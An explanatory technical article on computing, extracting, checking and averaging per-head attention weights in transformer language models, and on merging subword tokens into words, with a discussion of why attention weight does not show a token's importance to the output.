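# Average attention per head over tokens and words in a transformer, and whether attention shows importance

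## What attention weights are and what is being averaged

A transformer is a kind of neural network, and most current language models are transformers or close relatives of them. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation. Every transformer contains many small units called attention heads. For each position in a text, a head computes what share of information to draw from each position available to it. These shares are numbers from 0 to 1 called attention weights. For one head and one text, they form a square table called the attention matrix. Averaging these matrices over a large collection of texts (a corpus) gives one average attention matrix per head. People read this average as a record of what the head attends to. Many also read it as a measure of which words matter to the model, which is a different and much stronger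 claim.

### Tokens, layers and heads

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, each of which may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. The tokens come from a fixed vocabulary, which has 50,257 entries for GPT-2, an early OpenAI model still widely used in research, and 201,088 for OpenAI's more recent gpt-oss models. Common words usually have their own token, while rarer words are split into several. *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) studied BERT, a language model from Google, and about 8% of the words in its data were split. Converting a table of weights between tokens into one between words therefore requires a rule for handling split words.

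A word type is also distinct from its occurrences. "Dog" is one word type, but a corpus may contain ten thousand occurrences of it, each with its own position, neighbouring words and attention weights.

The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (512 of them in the base version of the original transformer). A stack of layers then revises these vectors. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions, and a feed-forward network, which processes each position separately. The word "not" can therefore affect the vector at the position of "good" only through attention. All information that passes between words goes through the attention weights, which is a large part of why they look so promising as an explanation.

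By the upper layers, a position's vector no longer represents only its own token. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) gives the example "October was cold". The first position belongs to "October" at every layer, but its vector changes from layer to layer. A head in layer 10 that draws on a position gets that layer's version of the vector, including whatever earlier layers have mixed in from elsewhere in the text.

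Each layer runs several heads in parallel, and each head has its own learned parameters and its own attention weights. The base version of BERT has 12 layers of 12 heads, so it produces 144 attention matrices for every text, one per head. The larger model in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) has 36 layers of 64 heads, or 2,304 heads in total.

### How one head computes its weights

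The head multiplies the vector at each position $i$ by three learned matrices to get three shorter vectors, the query $q_i$, the key $k_i$ and the value vector $v_i$. Queries and keys determine how much information flows between two positions, and the value vector is that information. The query position is the one the head is updating, and the key positions are the ones it draws from.

For query position $i$ and key position $j$, the head takes the dot product of query and key (multiply matching entries, add up the results) and divides by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key. This gives a score:

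$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

Vaswani and colleagues divided by $\sqrt{d_k}$ because dot products of long vectors tend to be large. If the entries of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$. The paper's model used $d_k = 64$, so a typical score would be around 8 in size, and dividing by $\sqrt{64} = 8$ brings it back to around 1. Without the division, almost all the weight would often go to one position, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that this would stall learning.

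A function called softmax turns the scores into weights, and the head's output at position $i$ is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{l} e^{s_{il}}} \qquad\qquad o_i = \sum_{j} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j$$

In matrix form, this is the standard formula $\mathrm{softmax}(QK^{\top}/\sqrt{d_k})\,V$. The layer then joins the outputs of all its heads, multiplies the result by another learned matrix and adds the product to the vector already at position $i$.

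For the three tokens "dogs", "chase" and "cats", a head's row of scores for updating the position of "cats" might be 2 for "dogs", 1 for "chase" and 0 for "cats" itself. The exponentials are $e^2 = 7.39$, $e^1 = 2.72$ and $e^0 = 1$, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by that total gives weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the value vectors were (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the output would be (0.76, 0.33).

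The weights depend only on the differences between scores, so scores of 12, 11 and 10 would give the same three weights. Each weight is a share relative to the other available positions, not an absolute amount, so it can change even when nothing about its own token has changed. If the score of "cats" rises from 0 to 2, the weight on "dogs" drops from 0.67 to 0.42, because "cats" now has the same score as "dogs".

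### Rows, columns and the causal mask

An attention matrix has query positions as rows and key positions as columns. Softmax normalizes each row to sum to 1 but does not normalize the columns. A column's sum is the total attention one token receives from all query positions, and it can be close to 0 or far above 1. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink in Transformers*, call this sum the token's cumulative attention score. In a text of $n$ tokens, the whole matrix sums to $n$, so the average column sum is 1.

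The kind of model determines which cells can be above zero. BERT, which Google trained to fill in hidden words, is bidirectional, so every position can draw on the words before and after it. Models that generate text from left to right use a causal mask, which lets each position attend only to itself and earlier positions. The whole text is present during training, so without the mask the model could copy the next token instead of predicting it. Vaswani and colleagues implemented the mask by setting the forbidden scores to $-\infty$ before the softmax. Since $e^{-\infty} = 0$, those cells get a weight of zero, and the weights of the allowed positions sum to 1.

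The table applies both rules to the "dogs chase cats" example, assuming each of the three query positions produces the scores 2, 1 and 0.

| Query position | No mask: "dogs" | No mask: "chase" | No mask: "cats" | Causal mask: "dogs" | Causal mask: "chase" | Causal mask: "cats" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "dogs" | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "chase" | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0 |
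| "cats" | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Column sum | 2.00 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 2.40 | 0.51 | 0.09 |

With the causal mask, the first token can attend only to itself, so its weight on itself is 1 whatever its score. Early tokens also receive weight from more rows than late ones do. If a head spread its weight evenly over the allowed positions in a text of 128 tokens, the first token would receive $1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \dots + \tfrac1{128} \approx 5.4$ in total, and the last would receive 0.008. A column sum from a causal model therefore depends on both the head's scores and this effect of position.

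In some newer models, the weights in a row can sum to less than 1. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, for example, add a learned term for each head to the softmax denominator, which *Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026) writes as $e^{s}$. If $s$ were 0 in the example, the denominator would grow from 11.11 to 12.11, the weights would fall to 0.61, 0.22 and 0.08, and about 8% of the row would go to no token. Half of the attention layers in the gpt-oss models also restrict each position to a window of 128 tokens.

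Some recent models have no attention matrix in most of their layers. In Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models, three out of four layers use linear attention, which takes less compute than full softmax attention. According to *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026), the largest version has full softmax attention in 15 of its 60 layers. An average attention matrix for that model covers only those 15 layers.

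### What a per-head average is, and who uses it

To get an average for one head, a researcher runs many texts through the model, records the head's matrix for each, and averages them. The third row can belong to "cats" in one text and to "of" in another, so the result depends heavily on whether the researcher averages by position, by word type, or by a class of tokens such as nouns or punctuation.

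Adler and colleagues average attention by token type. For each occurrence of type $s$ as the query, they add up its attention weights on all occurrences of type $t$ in its context, counting zero if there are none. They then average these totals over all occurrences of $s$ in the corpus to get the entry $P_{st}$. Each row of $P$ sums to 1 because it is an average of attention rows that each sum to 1.

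The most common use of these averages is to find specialised heads. Clark and colleagues ran 1,000 Wikipedia passages through BERT and found four heads that put more than half of their weight, on average, on the token just before the query position, and five that did the same for the token just after it. *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model* (Vig and Belinkov, 2019) describes a GPT-2 head that gave 43% of its attention to nouns, compared with a mean of 21% over all heads. Both figures exclude attention to the first token of each sentence.

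The method is still in use. *Through the Bottleneck* (2026) sorts the 192 heads of a small model by their scores on 50 short passages, including the share of attention weight on the previous token, on the start of the text and within a five-token window. Another score identifies induction heads, which attend to whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token and so help the model continue a repeated phrase. The paper found five, all in layer 12. Fifty passages of 64 tokens is a small sample, but it is enough to identify a head that puts most of its weight on the previous token.

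Scholars of language also add up attention across a body of texts to study which words go together. In *Decoding Self-Attention*, a 2026 conference paper, Vanni, Longrée and Mayaffre trained tiny two-head models on Emmanuel Macron's speeches, Cicero and Shakespeare's plays. They ran the training texts back through each model and summed the attention between every pair of words, in both directions. The totals separated pronouns and auxiliary verbs from topic nouns in Macron's speeches, and grouped prepositions together in Cicero. They also correlated strongly with simple counts of how often two words occur near each other, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.97 depending on the corpus and window size.

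Some of that correlation arises because Vanni and colleagues summed attention. A pair of words that occurs together a hundred times adds a hundred terms to its sum, however small each one is. The mean per co-occurrence would be a fairer test of whether attention adds any information beyond co-occurrence counts.

Other evidence suggests that average attention adds information beyond co-occurrence counts. Adler and colleagues used their average attention matrices to predict how the mean vector of each common token type changes from layer to layer. In GPT-2, the predicted and measured vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.91, where 1 means the same direction. The similarity fell to 0.83 when co-occurrence counts replaced attention.

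### Where the weight goes, and what the output depends on

All of these uses concern where a head puts its weight, which the matrix shows directly. The matrix alone cannot show whether the model's output depends on the tokens that receive the weight. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) distinguishes observing a model from intervening in it. Attention patterns can suggest what a model relies on, but confirming it requires changing something and seeing what happens. Researchers argued over this difference in 2019, and much of the confusion around attention still comes from treating attention weight as proof of reliance.

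Clark and colleagues describe attention weights as governing how "important" each token is for the next vector at the query position. This is fair within a single head, where the weight multiplies the token's value vector, but the word makes it easy to assume that the token also matters to the model as a whole. Their own results show that a high weight may imply little about a token's effect on the model. In layers 6 to 10, over half of BERT's attention went to a separator marker that the input format places at the end of each text, compared with about 1/64 if attention were spread evenly. Yet the gradients for this attention were very small, meaning that small changes in the weights would barely alter the model's performance.

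Here, importance means how much the model's output changes when a token, or the information from it, is removed. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, use a definition of this kind and give it a formula. Let $X$ be the input, $Y$ the text that the model generated from it, and $S$ a set of tokens in $X$. The effect of removing $S$ is the drop in the log-probability of $Y$:

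$$\log p(Y \mid X) \;-\; \log p(Y \mid X \text{ without } S)$$

If removing a name from a question cuts the probability of the original answer from 0.50 to 0.05, the drop in natural log probability is 2.3. If removing a comma cuts it from 0.50 to 0.49, the drop is 0.02. Unlike a row of attention weights, these scores don't have to add up to a fixed total. Every token in a text can score near zero, several can score high at once, and a distracting token can score below zero because removing it makes the answer more probable. Each score applies to only one output, so a date may be crucial to one answer and irrelevant to another.

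An example from Cohen-Wang and colleagues shows the difference between where a head puts its weight and which words an answer depends on. They gave a small model, Phi-3.5-mini, a report of an American football game and asked for the length of a certain kicker's shortest field goal. The model answered 21 yards and listed his three field goals as 27, 21 and 25 yards. As it generated that list, one head in layer 19 put high weights on those three numbers in the report. Two other heads, in layers 6 and 25, put theirs on seemingly unrelated parts of the text. All three patterns accurately show where a head's weight went, but finding which words the answer depended on would require deleting some words and running the model again.

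## Getting attention weights out of a model

A layer uses attention weights to mix value vectors and then discards the weights, so a researcher who wants them needs access to the model's internals. That rules out models that companies offer only through a website or a programming interface. For models with public parameters, such as GPT-2, gpt-oss and Qwen3.5, the usual tool is Transformers, a software library from Hugging Face. The library changes quickly, so anyone publishing attention results should record the exact version. Releasebot's *transformers Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists version 5.21.0 on October 26, 2026 and version 5.22.0 three days later.

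The procedure is to prepare the texts, run the model on them, capture each layer's weights and check those weights before averaging anything.

### Preparing the texts

A model's tokenizer may add tokens that were not in the text. Llama tokenizers put a start token before the text by default, but GPT-2's does not. BERT's adds a marker at the start and a separator at the end. Added tokens get their own rows and columns in the attention matrix. They also change the other cells, because the first token often receives a large share of the attention in each row. The safest choice is to format every text as in the model's training and record which positions hold added tokens.

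The first token can distort measurements of attention. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) measured how average attention falls with distance in texts cut to at most 512 tokens. In Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, attention to the token 95 positions back was 87% lower than attention to the token 5 positions back, but attention to the token 100 positions back was 3.7 times as high as at 5. They excluded the distance of 100 from the analysis because, under their sampling scheme, that position coincided with the start of the text.

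Chat models also require a decision about whether to use the chat template, a fixed layout with special markers around each turn. Developers train the models on conversations in this layout. A study of how the model answers questions should use it, but a study of ordinary prose can leave it out, though the model then gets a format unlike its chat training. Templates often include a start token already, so tokenizing the formatted text with default settings can add a second one. Printing the first few tokens shows whether this has happened.

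Attention weights are easiest to average over texts of equal length. A researcher might cut each document into pieces of 512 tokens, including the start token of each piece, and drop the remainder. Every position then occurs equally often, and no text needs padding, the filler tokens that make shorter texts as long as the longest one in a batch. A piece should not run from one document into the next, or the second document's tokens will attend to unrelated text.

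If padding is unavoidable, the model also needs a list that marks real tokens with 1 and padding with 0. Hugging Face's *GptOss*, the library's page on the gpt-oss models, calls this list the attention mask, although it is separate from the causal mask. The list gives padding columns zero weight, but the model still computes a row for every padding position, and the researcher has to discard those rows.

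In a causal model with padding on the right, real tokens do not attend to the padding, even without a mask that marks it, because they cannot attend to later positions. With padding on the left, or in a bidirectional model such as BERT, they would attend to it if the mask were missing. Left padding also shifts the text, so the first row of the attention matrix belongs to a padding token rather than to the text's first token.

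### Running the model and capturing the weights

The model should process each finished text in a single pass, which gives a square matrix of attention weights for each head. During generation, the library normally saves the keys and values of earlier tokens and processes only the newest token, so each step gives one row per head. If the model generated the text, feeding the prompt and answer back in together is simpler than collecting these rows. Because of the causal mask, each row is the same as it was during generation, apart from rounding.

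The model should also be in evaluation mode, which is the default when the library loads a trained model. In training mode, some models apply dropout, which sets a random share of the attention weights to zero and scales up the rest.

If the user sets `output_attentions=True`, the library returns one array of post-softmax weights per attention layer. Each array has four dimensions: text, head, query position and key position. Indices start at 0, so `attentions[5][0, 3, 10, 7]` is the weight that position 10 gives to position 7 in head 3 of layer 5, for the first text in the batch.

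Hugging Face's *Tracing model intermediate outputs* describes how the library collects these blocks. The library attaches a function, called a hook, to each attention module, the code that computes one layer's attention. After the module runs, the hook collects its second output, the weights. The library finds the modules by their exact class, so if someone builds a model by hand with a replacement attention module and does not register the new class, the hooks never run and the weights are missing.

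A researcher can attach a hook of this kind directly and add up the weights as they appear:

```
model = load(name, attention = "eager"), in evaluation mode
total[layer] = zeros(heads, n, n) in 32-bit, for each attention layer
count = 0

hook(layer, outputs):
    w = outputs[1]              # texts x heads x queries x keys
    check(w)
    total[layer] += sum of w over the texts in the batch

attach hook to every attention module
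for each batch of texts, all n tokens long:
    run model(batch) without gradients or saved keys and values
    count += number of texts in the batch
```

Here `output_attentions` stays off, so the program can free one layer's weights before it computes the next layer's.

### Why fast implementations return no weights

In the pseudocode, "eager" is the library's name for its basic attention code. According to Hugging Face's *Attention backends*, all the implementations perform the same computation, but the basic one builds the full attention matrix in memory, which makes it slow on long texts. The default is SDPA (scaled dot product attention), a function built into PyTorch, which the library runs on. If a user requests attention weights under SDPA, the library logs a warning and doesn't return them.

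FlashAttention, one of the fast methods, processes the keys in small blocks that fit into the processor's fastest memory. For each row, it keeps only a running total of the exponentials and a running sum of the value vectors multiplied by them. In the earlier "dogs chase cats" example, the scores were 2, 1 and 0 and the value vectors were (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Suppose the first block contains "dogs" and "chase". After that block, the total is 7.39 + 2.72 = 10.11 and the sum is (7.39, 2.72). "Cats" then brings them to 11.11 and (8.39, 3.72), and dividing one by the other gives the correct output, (0.76, 0.33). The weight of 0.67 on "dogs" was never in memory. Computing it requires the final total of 11.11, and by then the method has already discarded the exponential for "dogs". (Real implementations also subtract the largest score so far, to keep the exponentials from overflowing.)

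Selecting a fast implementation does not always save memory. Some layers of Google's Gemma 4 have unusually long keys of 512 entries. Hugging Face's *Fix silent SDPA math-kernel fallback for GQA* reports that SDPA silently switched to a slower method for these layers. That method kept all the scores in memory, so it ran out of memory on long texts.

The simplest way to get the weights is to load the model with `attn_implementation="eager"`. If that is too slow or uses too much memory, a researcher can recompute only the rows of interest from the queries and keys. Some fast methods can return the logarithm of each row's total, $L_i = \ln \sum_l e^{s_{il}}$, and any single weight is then

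$$\alpha_{ij} = e^{s_{ij} - L_i}$$

For "dogs", $L_i = \ln 11.11 = 2.41$, and $e^{2 - 2.41}$ is about 0.67 (0.665 before rounding). The queries and keys have to be the ones the model uses in the dot product, after every adjustment. Many models rotate both vectors by an angle that depends on position, and some also rescale them. According to Releasebot, Flint, a model that the library added in October 2026, rescales each head's queries and keys in some such way. Weights recomputed from the vectors before these steps are wrong, even though each row still sums to 1.

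A third route is to register a custom attention function with the library. The function returns the layer's output and, optionally, the weights, which it can also add to a running sum. Hugging Face warns that the user must also register a mask function under the same name, or the library will pass no mask at all. Hugging Face's *Warn about forgetting attention mask functions* describes a project in which this mistake let the model see the tokens it was supposed to predict.

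A mask in the wrong format can do similar damage. The eager code adds the mask to the scores, so allowed cells need a 0 and forbidden ones need $-\infty$. A common mistake is to mark allowed cells with 1 and forbidden ones with 0, as in the padding list. In the row for "dogs", which under a causal mask can attend only to itself, the scores 2, 1 and 0 would become 3, 1 and 0. The weights would be 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04 instead of 1, 0 and 0. They still add up to 1 apart from rounding, so checking the row's sum would not reveal the error.

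### How much memory the weights take

The attention weights for one text take up (layers) × (heads per layer) × (tokens)² × (bytes per weight). For 32 layers of 32 heads and 4,096 tokens, at 2 bytes per weight, that is 32 × 32 × 4,096² × 2 bytes, or about 34 GB.

| Model | Tokens | Bytes per weight | One layer | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small (12 layers of 12 heads) | 1,024 | 4 | 0.05 GB | 0.6 GB |
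| 32 layers of 32 heads | 512 | 2 | 0.02 GB | 0.5 GB |
| 32 layers of 32 heads | 4,096 | 2 | 1.1 GB | 34 GB |
| gpt-oss-120b (36 layers of 64 heads) | 4,096 | 2 | 2.1 GB | 77 GB |

Doubling the text length quadruples the memory. Storing the 34 GB for each of 10,000 texts would take about 344 terabytes. With a running sum, the program needs memory for one layer's weights at a time, some working space, and the sum, whose size does not depend on the number of texts.

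The sum can still be large, because it has a cell for every pair of positions in every head. For the 32-layer model at 4,096 tokens, it takes 69 GB at 4 bytes per cell. Cutting the texts to 512 tokens reduces this to 1.1 GB. Alternatively, the hook can add up the weights by token class. With 20 classes, each head needs only a 20-by-20 table of totals. The tables for all 1,024 heads take less than 2 MB, plus the counts needed to turn totals into averages.

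The running sum needs 4 bytes per cell, even if the weights use only 2. Many models use a 2-byte format called bfloat16, which has only two or three significant digits. If a cell's weight were 0.5 in every text, its total in bfloat16 would reach 128 after 256 texts and then stop growing, because 128.5 rounds back to 128. After 10,000 texts, the average would be 0.013 instead of 0.5.

A study that needs only a few rows can avoid most of this. For example, the final token's row for all 1,024 heads takes about 8 MB, with 4,096 tokens and 2 bytes per weight.

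### Architectures that need special handling

Many current models use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of keys and values to save memory. The gpt-oss models have 64 query heads per layer but only 8 key-value heads, so eight query heads share each set of keys. Their queries still differ, so each of the 64 heads has its own attention matrix. The number of matrices per layer therefore equals the number of query heads, which is what Dangal and Shakya count. Llama-3.2-1B has 16 layers, each with 32 query heads and 8 key-value heads, so it produces 512 matrices per text, not 128.

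The eager code handles the sharing of key heads automatically. Someone who recomputes weights by hand has to pair each query head with the right key head. In gpt-oss, query heads 0 to 7 use key head 0, query heads 8 to 15 use key head 1, and so on.

Sliding windows, like the 128-token ones in gpt-oss, add another kind of zero. Most of Flint's layers have a window that covers the current token and the previous 512. For these layers, the eager code still returns a full square matrix, with zeros outside the window. The head could not attend to the tokens outside the window, but it could have attended more to a token inside the window that got a tiny weight. A researcher who studies attention at long distances should leave out the windowed layers or report them separately.

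The learned terms that make gpt-oss's rows sum to less than 1 are called sink terms, and Flint and DeepSeek-V4 have them too. Unsloth, a company that makes software for training models, reproduces the relevant code for gpt-oss. The code attaches the learned term to each row of scores as an extra column, applies the softmax and then drops that column. If $b$ is the learned term, the remaining weights in row $i$ add up to

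$$\sum_j \alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{L_i}}{e^{L_i} + e^{b}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,b - L_i}}$$

It is better not to divide each row by its sum to make it add up to 1 again, or at least to keep the original sums, because they affect the size of the head's output. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (Fu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows that a head's output equals the output from the rescaled weights multiplied by the row's sum. A row that sums to 0.1 and one that sums to 0.9 can look identical after rescaling, although the head's output is nine times as large in the second case if the value vectors are the same.

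Qwen3-Next, Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 scale each head's output by a learned gate with values between 0 and 1, as Fu and colleagues describe. The attention rows still sum to 1, and the attention matrix does not include the gate, so a researcher who wants to know how strongly a head contributes has to record the gate values too.

The linear-attention layers in these Qwen models have no attention matrix. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, explains that this is because they carry a fixed-size state through the text instead of comparing all pairs of positions. Hugging Face documents a Qwen3.5 setting, `layer_types`, that labels each layer as either `linear_attention` or `full_attention`. The extraction code should read this list, skip the linear layers and keep the original layer numbers. Since three linear layers come before each full one, the first matrix belongs to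 the fourth layer. Filling the gaps with zeros would wrongly lower any average over layers.

DeepSeek's recent models depart from the standard matrix in other ways. Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V3.2* describes a small scoring module that compares each query with every earlier key and selects a subset of tokens. The main attention covers only that subset, so a zero can mean that the scoring module left the token out. According to Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4*, some of that model's layers compress keys and values by a factor of four along the text. A column in these layers represents a blend of several tokens, and the weights alone cannot show how to divide the column's weight among those tokens. For these layers, it is better to report attention to blocks of text than to invent a token-by-token matrix.

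### Checking the weights

The most basic check is that the weights exist and have the right shape, with one matrix per query head in every layer that has attention. This check is worth automating because an error in version 5 stopped CLIP, a model that links images and text, from returning attention weights even when users asked for them. Hugging Face's *Fix CLIPOutput attentions not being returned* restored them.

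Four further checks catch most of the remaining errors:

- **Row sums.** Each real token's row should sum to 1, or to less than 1 in a model with learned sink terms. Bfloat16 can change each weight by up to 0.4% of its value, so sums between 0.996 and 1.004 are fine if the program adds them up in 32-bit.
- **Zeros above the diagonal.** In a causal model, every cell to the right of the diagonal should be exactly 0. Without a learned sink term, the first row should be a 1 followed by zeros.
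- **No weight on padding.** Every real token's row should have zeros in the padding columns. Running one short text alone and again in a padded batch should give the same weights, apart from rounding.
- **Matching outputs.** The model's predictions should be nearly the same under eager and a fast implementation. The library's `set_attn_implementation` function switches between them without reloading the model. SDPA does not support gpt-oss, so the comparison there has to use FlashAttention or FlexAttention, another fast method.

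No single check catches all five errors. The check in the last column, for weights that a researcher has recomputed by hand, is to multiply them by the value vectors and compare the result with the head's actual output.

| Error | Row sums | Above the diagonal | Padding columns | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout is on | Wrong | Fine | Fine | Differ |
| A custom function gets no mask | Fine | Wrong | Wrong | Differ |
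| The padding list is missing, with padding on the left | Fine | Fine | Wrong | Match |
| Recomputation pairs query heads with the wrong keys | Fine | Fine | Fine | Differ |
| The text has two start tokens | Fine | Fine | Fine | Match |

Comparing outputs is the strongest of these checks on the code, but it cannot detect a mistake in the input, because both implementations receive the same faulty text. This comparison has caught errors in the library. Requesting attention weights from a Llama model under SDPA could once trigger a masking bug and change the model's results. Hugging Face's *Fix llama model sdpa attention forward function masking bug when output_attentions=True* corrected this and the same code in Gemma, Cohere, DBRX and OLMo models, and added tests that the SDPA and eager outputs match.

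The comparison should cover only real tokens. In a Hugging Face forum thread, *GPT2Model model output inconsistency between different transformers versions*, a user found that GPT-2's outputs had changed after a library update, but only at masked positions. SDPA had become the default, and switching back to eager attention removed the difference. Outputs at padding positions are meaningless under either implementation, so a mismatch there doesn't matter if the researcher has excluded those rows from the sums.

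## Combining tokens into words

Most questions about language concern words, so the next step is to merge the rows and columns of split words. If the tokenizer splits "unhappy" into "un" and "##happy" (BERT uses "##" to mark a token that continues a word), the word has two rows and two columns.

### The sum-and-mean rule

The usual rule for merging tokens into words is to add the attention weights going to the tokens of a split word and average the weights coming from them. The rule comes from Clark and colleagues, who wanted to compare BERT's heads with grammatical annotations that link whole words. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Align Better with Humans than LLMs Do during Natural Reading?*, applied it to every head of several causal models to test whether attention predicts when readers' eyes jump back to an earlier word.

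Suppose a head in a bidirectional model produces these weights:

| Query token | "The" | "un" | "##happy" | "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The" | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| "un" | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| "##happy" | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| "dog" | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Adding the two middle columns leaves three numbers per row: (0.1, 0.5, 0.4), (0.2, 0.6, 0.2), (0.3, 0.4, 0.3) and (0.1, 0.8, 0.1). Averaging the rows for "un" and "##happy" then gives the row for "unhappy", which is (0.25, 0.50, 0.25).

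Summing the columns for a word's tokens gives the total attention to that word, because the weights in each row are shares of one total. The weights from "The" to the two parts of "unhappy" are 0.2 and 0.3, so its weight to the whole word is 0.5. The rows are averaged because each already sums to 1, and adding two of them would give a total of 2. The token weights in the averaged row also produce exactly the mean of the head's outputs at "un" and "##happy".

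To write the rule as a matrix product, let $A$ be the token matrix and let $M$ have one row per token and one column per word, with $M_{jw} = 1$ if token $j$ belongs to word $w$ and 0 otherwise. Let $D$ be a diagonal matrix that contains the number of tokens in each word. The word matrix is

$$B = D^{-1} M^{\top} A\, M, \qquad M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \text{ in the example.}$$

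Multiplying by $M$ on the right adds columns. Multiplying by $M^{\top}$ on the left adds rows, and $D^{-1}$ turns those sums into means. To get the row sums of $B$, multiply it by a column of ones, written $\mathbf{1}$:

$$B\mathbf{1} = D^{-1}M^{\top}A\,M\mathbf{1} = D^{-1}M^{\top}A\mathbf{1} = D^{-1}M^{\top}\mathbf{1} = \mathbf{1}$$

The first simplification holds because each token belongs to exactly one word, so $M\mathbf{1} = \mathbf{1}$. The second holds because every attention row sums to 1. Finally, $M^{\top}\mathbf{1}$ counts the tokens in each word, and $D^{-1}$ divides by the same counts, which gives $\mathbf{1}$. If the model has learned sink terms, a word's row sums to the mean of its tokens' row sums instead of 1. Start tokens and separators need their own columns in $M$, or the weight on them is lost.

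The proof fails if we average over the receiving tokens, because the rows no longer sum to 1. The row for "The" becomes (0.1, 0.25, 0.4), which sums to 0.75, and the row for "dog" sums to 0.6. The more tokens a word has, the more of its weight is lost. For example, a five-token name that received half of a row's weight would count as 0.1.

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), on hidden backdoors in AI models, contains a mix-up of this kind. It describes adding the attention *from* the tokens of a split word and states that each word's attention still sums to 1, but the rows for the three-token word in its example would add up to 3. The mistake may be only in the description. Checking the row sums of the word matrices would show whether the code has it too.

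### Alternatives to the rule

The table applies six rules to the example. In the last four, the same operation merges both columns and rows.

| Rule | Row for "The" | Sum | Row for "unhappy" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add columns, average rows | 0.10, 0.50, 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.25, 0.50, 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Add columns, keep the last token's row | 0.10, 0.50, 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.30, 0.40, 0.30 | 1.00 |
| First token only | 0.10, 0.20, 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.20, 0.10, 0.20 | 0.50 |
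| Last token only | 0.10, 0.30, 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.30, 0.10, 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Maximum | 0.10, 0.30, 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.30, 0.50, 0.30 | 1.10 |
| Mean | 0.10, 0.25, 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.75 |

Using only the first token is simple and gives every word one row and one column. It is defensible in BERT, where the first token can attend to the rest of its word. Liu and Wu (2026), in *A Hierarchical and Attentional Analysis of Argument Structure Constructions in BERT*, represent each split word by its first token's vector, and then add up the attention that the subject, verb or object of a sentence receives. Their example is "artist", divided into "art" and "##ist". If they also used only the first token for the attention totals, they left out any attention to "##ist".

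In a causal model, the first token's row is a poor choice to represent a word. In "unhappy", the token "un" cannot attend to "happy", so its row would be the same if the next token were "likely". Of a word's tokens, only the last can attend to the whole word.

Experiments suggest that models assemble a word at its last token. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) trained a simple classifier on vectors from Meta's causal model Llama 2 7B to tell real words from shuffled fragments. It reached 89% accuracy with the last token's vector and 61% with the next-to-last token's. They also inserted the last token's vector into a prompt that asked the model to repeat a word. With vectors from the best layers, the model reproduced the full word in 64% of cases, though for about 23% of words no layer's vector worked.

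Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, intervened in the same model. They split "error" into "err" and "or", and "poor" into "po" and "or". They then ran the model on "error" but replaced one early layer's attention output at "or" with the output from the run on "poor". The vector near the end of the model then resembled the one for "poor" more than the one for "error". Over 6,409 such pairs, the swap closed 53% of the gap between the two runs. In a comparison with ordinary phrases such as "the cat" and "a cat", the swap closed 51% of the gap for split words and 6% for phrases. Twelve models showed the same general mechanism. In words of up to six tokens, the middle tokens passed information to the last one. The splits were artificial, since every word in the study also existed as a single token, but Kaplan and colleagues' repetition test used words that the tokenizer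 normally splits.

All this supports using the last token's row, but it doesn't justify ignoring weight that goes to the earlier tokens. In *Model-Aware Tokenizer Transfer*, Haltiuk and Smywiński-Pohl (2025) use the method in the second row of the table. They wanted to give a model a new tokenizer, so they had to compare attention between two ways of splitting the same text. They took each word's query from its last token, because that position predicts what comes next, and added up the contributions of all tokens in the attended word. The row still sums to 1 because it is one complete attention row with some columns added together.

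For causal models, this is probably a better default than averaging the rows, which includes positions where the model had seen only part of the word. The sum-and-mean rule is the natural choice for BERT, and it makes results comparable with earlier work. Computing both takes little extra effort, and a finding that appears under only one of them is suspect.

*Learning to Explain* (2026) uses the maximum, giving each word the highest score among its BERT tokens, and compares the results with words that people marked as relevant. This makes sense if finding any part of a marked word should count as finding the word. Attention weights combined this way are no longer shares. For example, the row for "unhappy" sums to 1.10 instead of 1. Words with more tokens also have more chances of a high score.

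### Why adding favours words with many tokens

If a head spread its weight evenly over a text of 20 tokens, a one-token word would receive 0.05 and a five-token name would receive 0.25. The name would receive more only because the tokenizer split it into more tokens. Tokenizers mostly split rare words, so ranking words by summed attention will tend to put rare words and names too high.

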